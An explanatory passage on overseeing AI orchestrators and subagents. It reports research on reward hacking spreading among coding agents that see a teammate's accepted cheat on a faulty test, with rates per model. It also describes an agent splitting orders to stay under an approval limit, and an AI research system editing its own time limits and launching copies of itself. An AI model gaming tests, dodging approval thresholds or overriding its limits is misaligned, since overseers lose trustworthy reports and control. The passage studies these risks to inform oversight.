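Even an accurate record can mislead an orchestrator if agents behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the problem instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

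Other agents could open a shared file of their teammates' code, which a program labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Every agent had the same instructions, and nobody had retrained the model.

Part of the explanation is that the label works like permission. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. The shared file also shows agents how to cheat, which may be why rejection gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

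The next table shows how often three models cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats the file contained.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

An orchestrator that went by the first column would choose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5.6-terra, though with 78 agents in each group that difference could be chance. After a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 is clearly the worse choice. If *s* is the share of jobs in which an agent sees one accepted cheat, the expected cheating rates are

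GPT-4.1: 9% + 77% × *s*

GPT-5.6-terra: 17% + 41% × *s*

The lines cross at *s* = 8/36, or about 22%, where 36 points is the difference between the two increases. Above that, GPT-5.6-terra cheats less. A solo record can't provide *s*, which depends on which other agents the orchestrator puts in the team and what the software accepts. It can't provide the second column either, so someone has to test each agent alongside others.

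Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the maker's name doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave. The experiments used only programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. We don't yet know whether a security subagent would start skipping files after seeing another one get away with it.

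Team design can reduce the problem. In one test without "accepted" labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did when an honest agent had posted a warning. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Starting a new agent for each job may also help. Agents that continued in the same conversation often cheated again on a new problem, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes.

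### Who judges the orchestrator?

The official started with a report they couldn't judge. If they let an orchestrator choose the models, they must judge the orchestrator, whose main product is the same kind of report. They could ask another AI to recommend an orchestrator, but they would need a reason to trust that recommendation. Adding more AI systems doesn't help unless someone has compared at least one system's choices with work of known quality.

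Reid and colleagues describe a project manager in nearly the same position, who lets an AI agent make technical decisions. The manager judges its proposals by cost and schedule but lacks the engineering knowledge to assess their security. The problem gets worse when the system usually works well, because people gradually stop looking for mistakes.

A central orchestrator also concentrates the risk. If it divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, every later step suffers, and the subagents usually can't see enough of the task to notice. Suppose an orchestrator divides a review without leaving anything out 90% of the time, its subagents do all their parts well 90% of the time, and it merges their results correctly 90% of the time. If these successes are independent, the final report is good 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Perfect subagents would raise this only to 81%. The whole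 system can therefore perform poorly even when each model in it has a good record.

Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Testers should therefore run the orchestrator with the subagents, permissions and shared files it will have in practice, and grade its final reports. A five-step plan with seven possible workers allows 7⁵ = 16,807 assignments, even with the same instructions, so testers can only sample the orchestrator's work and repeat the test when somebody changes a model.

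There is still a good argument for using an orchestrator. One expert test of a complete system could serve hundreds of cities, and each official would have to understand one result instead of comparing many models. A tested orchestrator may also choose subagents much better than someone who can't read code. But trusting it is reasonable only because of the person who graded the test, and the official still has to find out whether the test covered systems like theirs.

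### The controls left to people

The official can keep some control without judging the orchestrator's work. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to control "what an agent can do rather than what it thinks", just as they require employees to get approval for large payments. The main controls are the approved set of models, their permissions, their budgets and the power to stop them.

| Control | What the official can confirm | What it can't prevent |
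|---|---|---|
| Approved set | Which models took part | A bad plan that uses approved models |
| Permissions | What each agent can open or change | A weakness missing from the report |
| Budget | Money, time and steps used | Poor work within the limit |
| Stopping | Whether the agents are still running | Harm that nobody notices in time |

The approved set lets the official control which companies see the billing code. It gives less control over quality, because somebody else has to know which models are good. Nielsen and colleagues show that restricting the set is practical. After extra training with randomly chosen pools of workers, the Conductor could work with only the models a user allowed. But a very small set is risky, because if every subagent uses the same model, one flaw in it could affect the whole review.

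Permissions give the most control over damage. If the agents can read only a copy of the code, they can't alter the city's payment records, however badly the orchestrator plans. But the official must consider the agents' combined permissions, because a subagent that can read confidential records and another that can send messages outside the city could leak data together, even if each does its job correctly. Permissions also don't prevent the harm caused when someone believes a bad report.

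The official can require approval before some actions. Writer's software can pause a job until a person answers, with no charge for further model calls during the wait. This works well for requests to spend money or close the payment page, because the official understands the consequences. Approving a technical change to the login code without that understanding would be little more than a formality.

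A budget can limit the number of steps as well as the cost. The Conductor's plans have at most five steps, and Ali and colleagues limit an agent to 50 rounds of work. A limit that is too tight may harm the review, since difficult problems can need more steps. Limits also have to apply to the total. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that needs approval for orders above $10,000 splits them into orders of $9,999.

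The agents must also be unable to change the limits. The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research, sometimes ran into the time limits on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend them. In another run it kept starting new copies of its own program until a person intervened.

That person could stop it because the number of programs was visibly growing. The official could also end a review that costs too much, keeps failing at the same step or tries to open forbidden files. An automatic rule can handle some of these cases faster. For example, Writer's software halts a model that makes the same failing request three times. But a review that misses the serious hole in the billing system would finish on time and within budget, and the official would have no reason to stop it.
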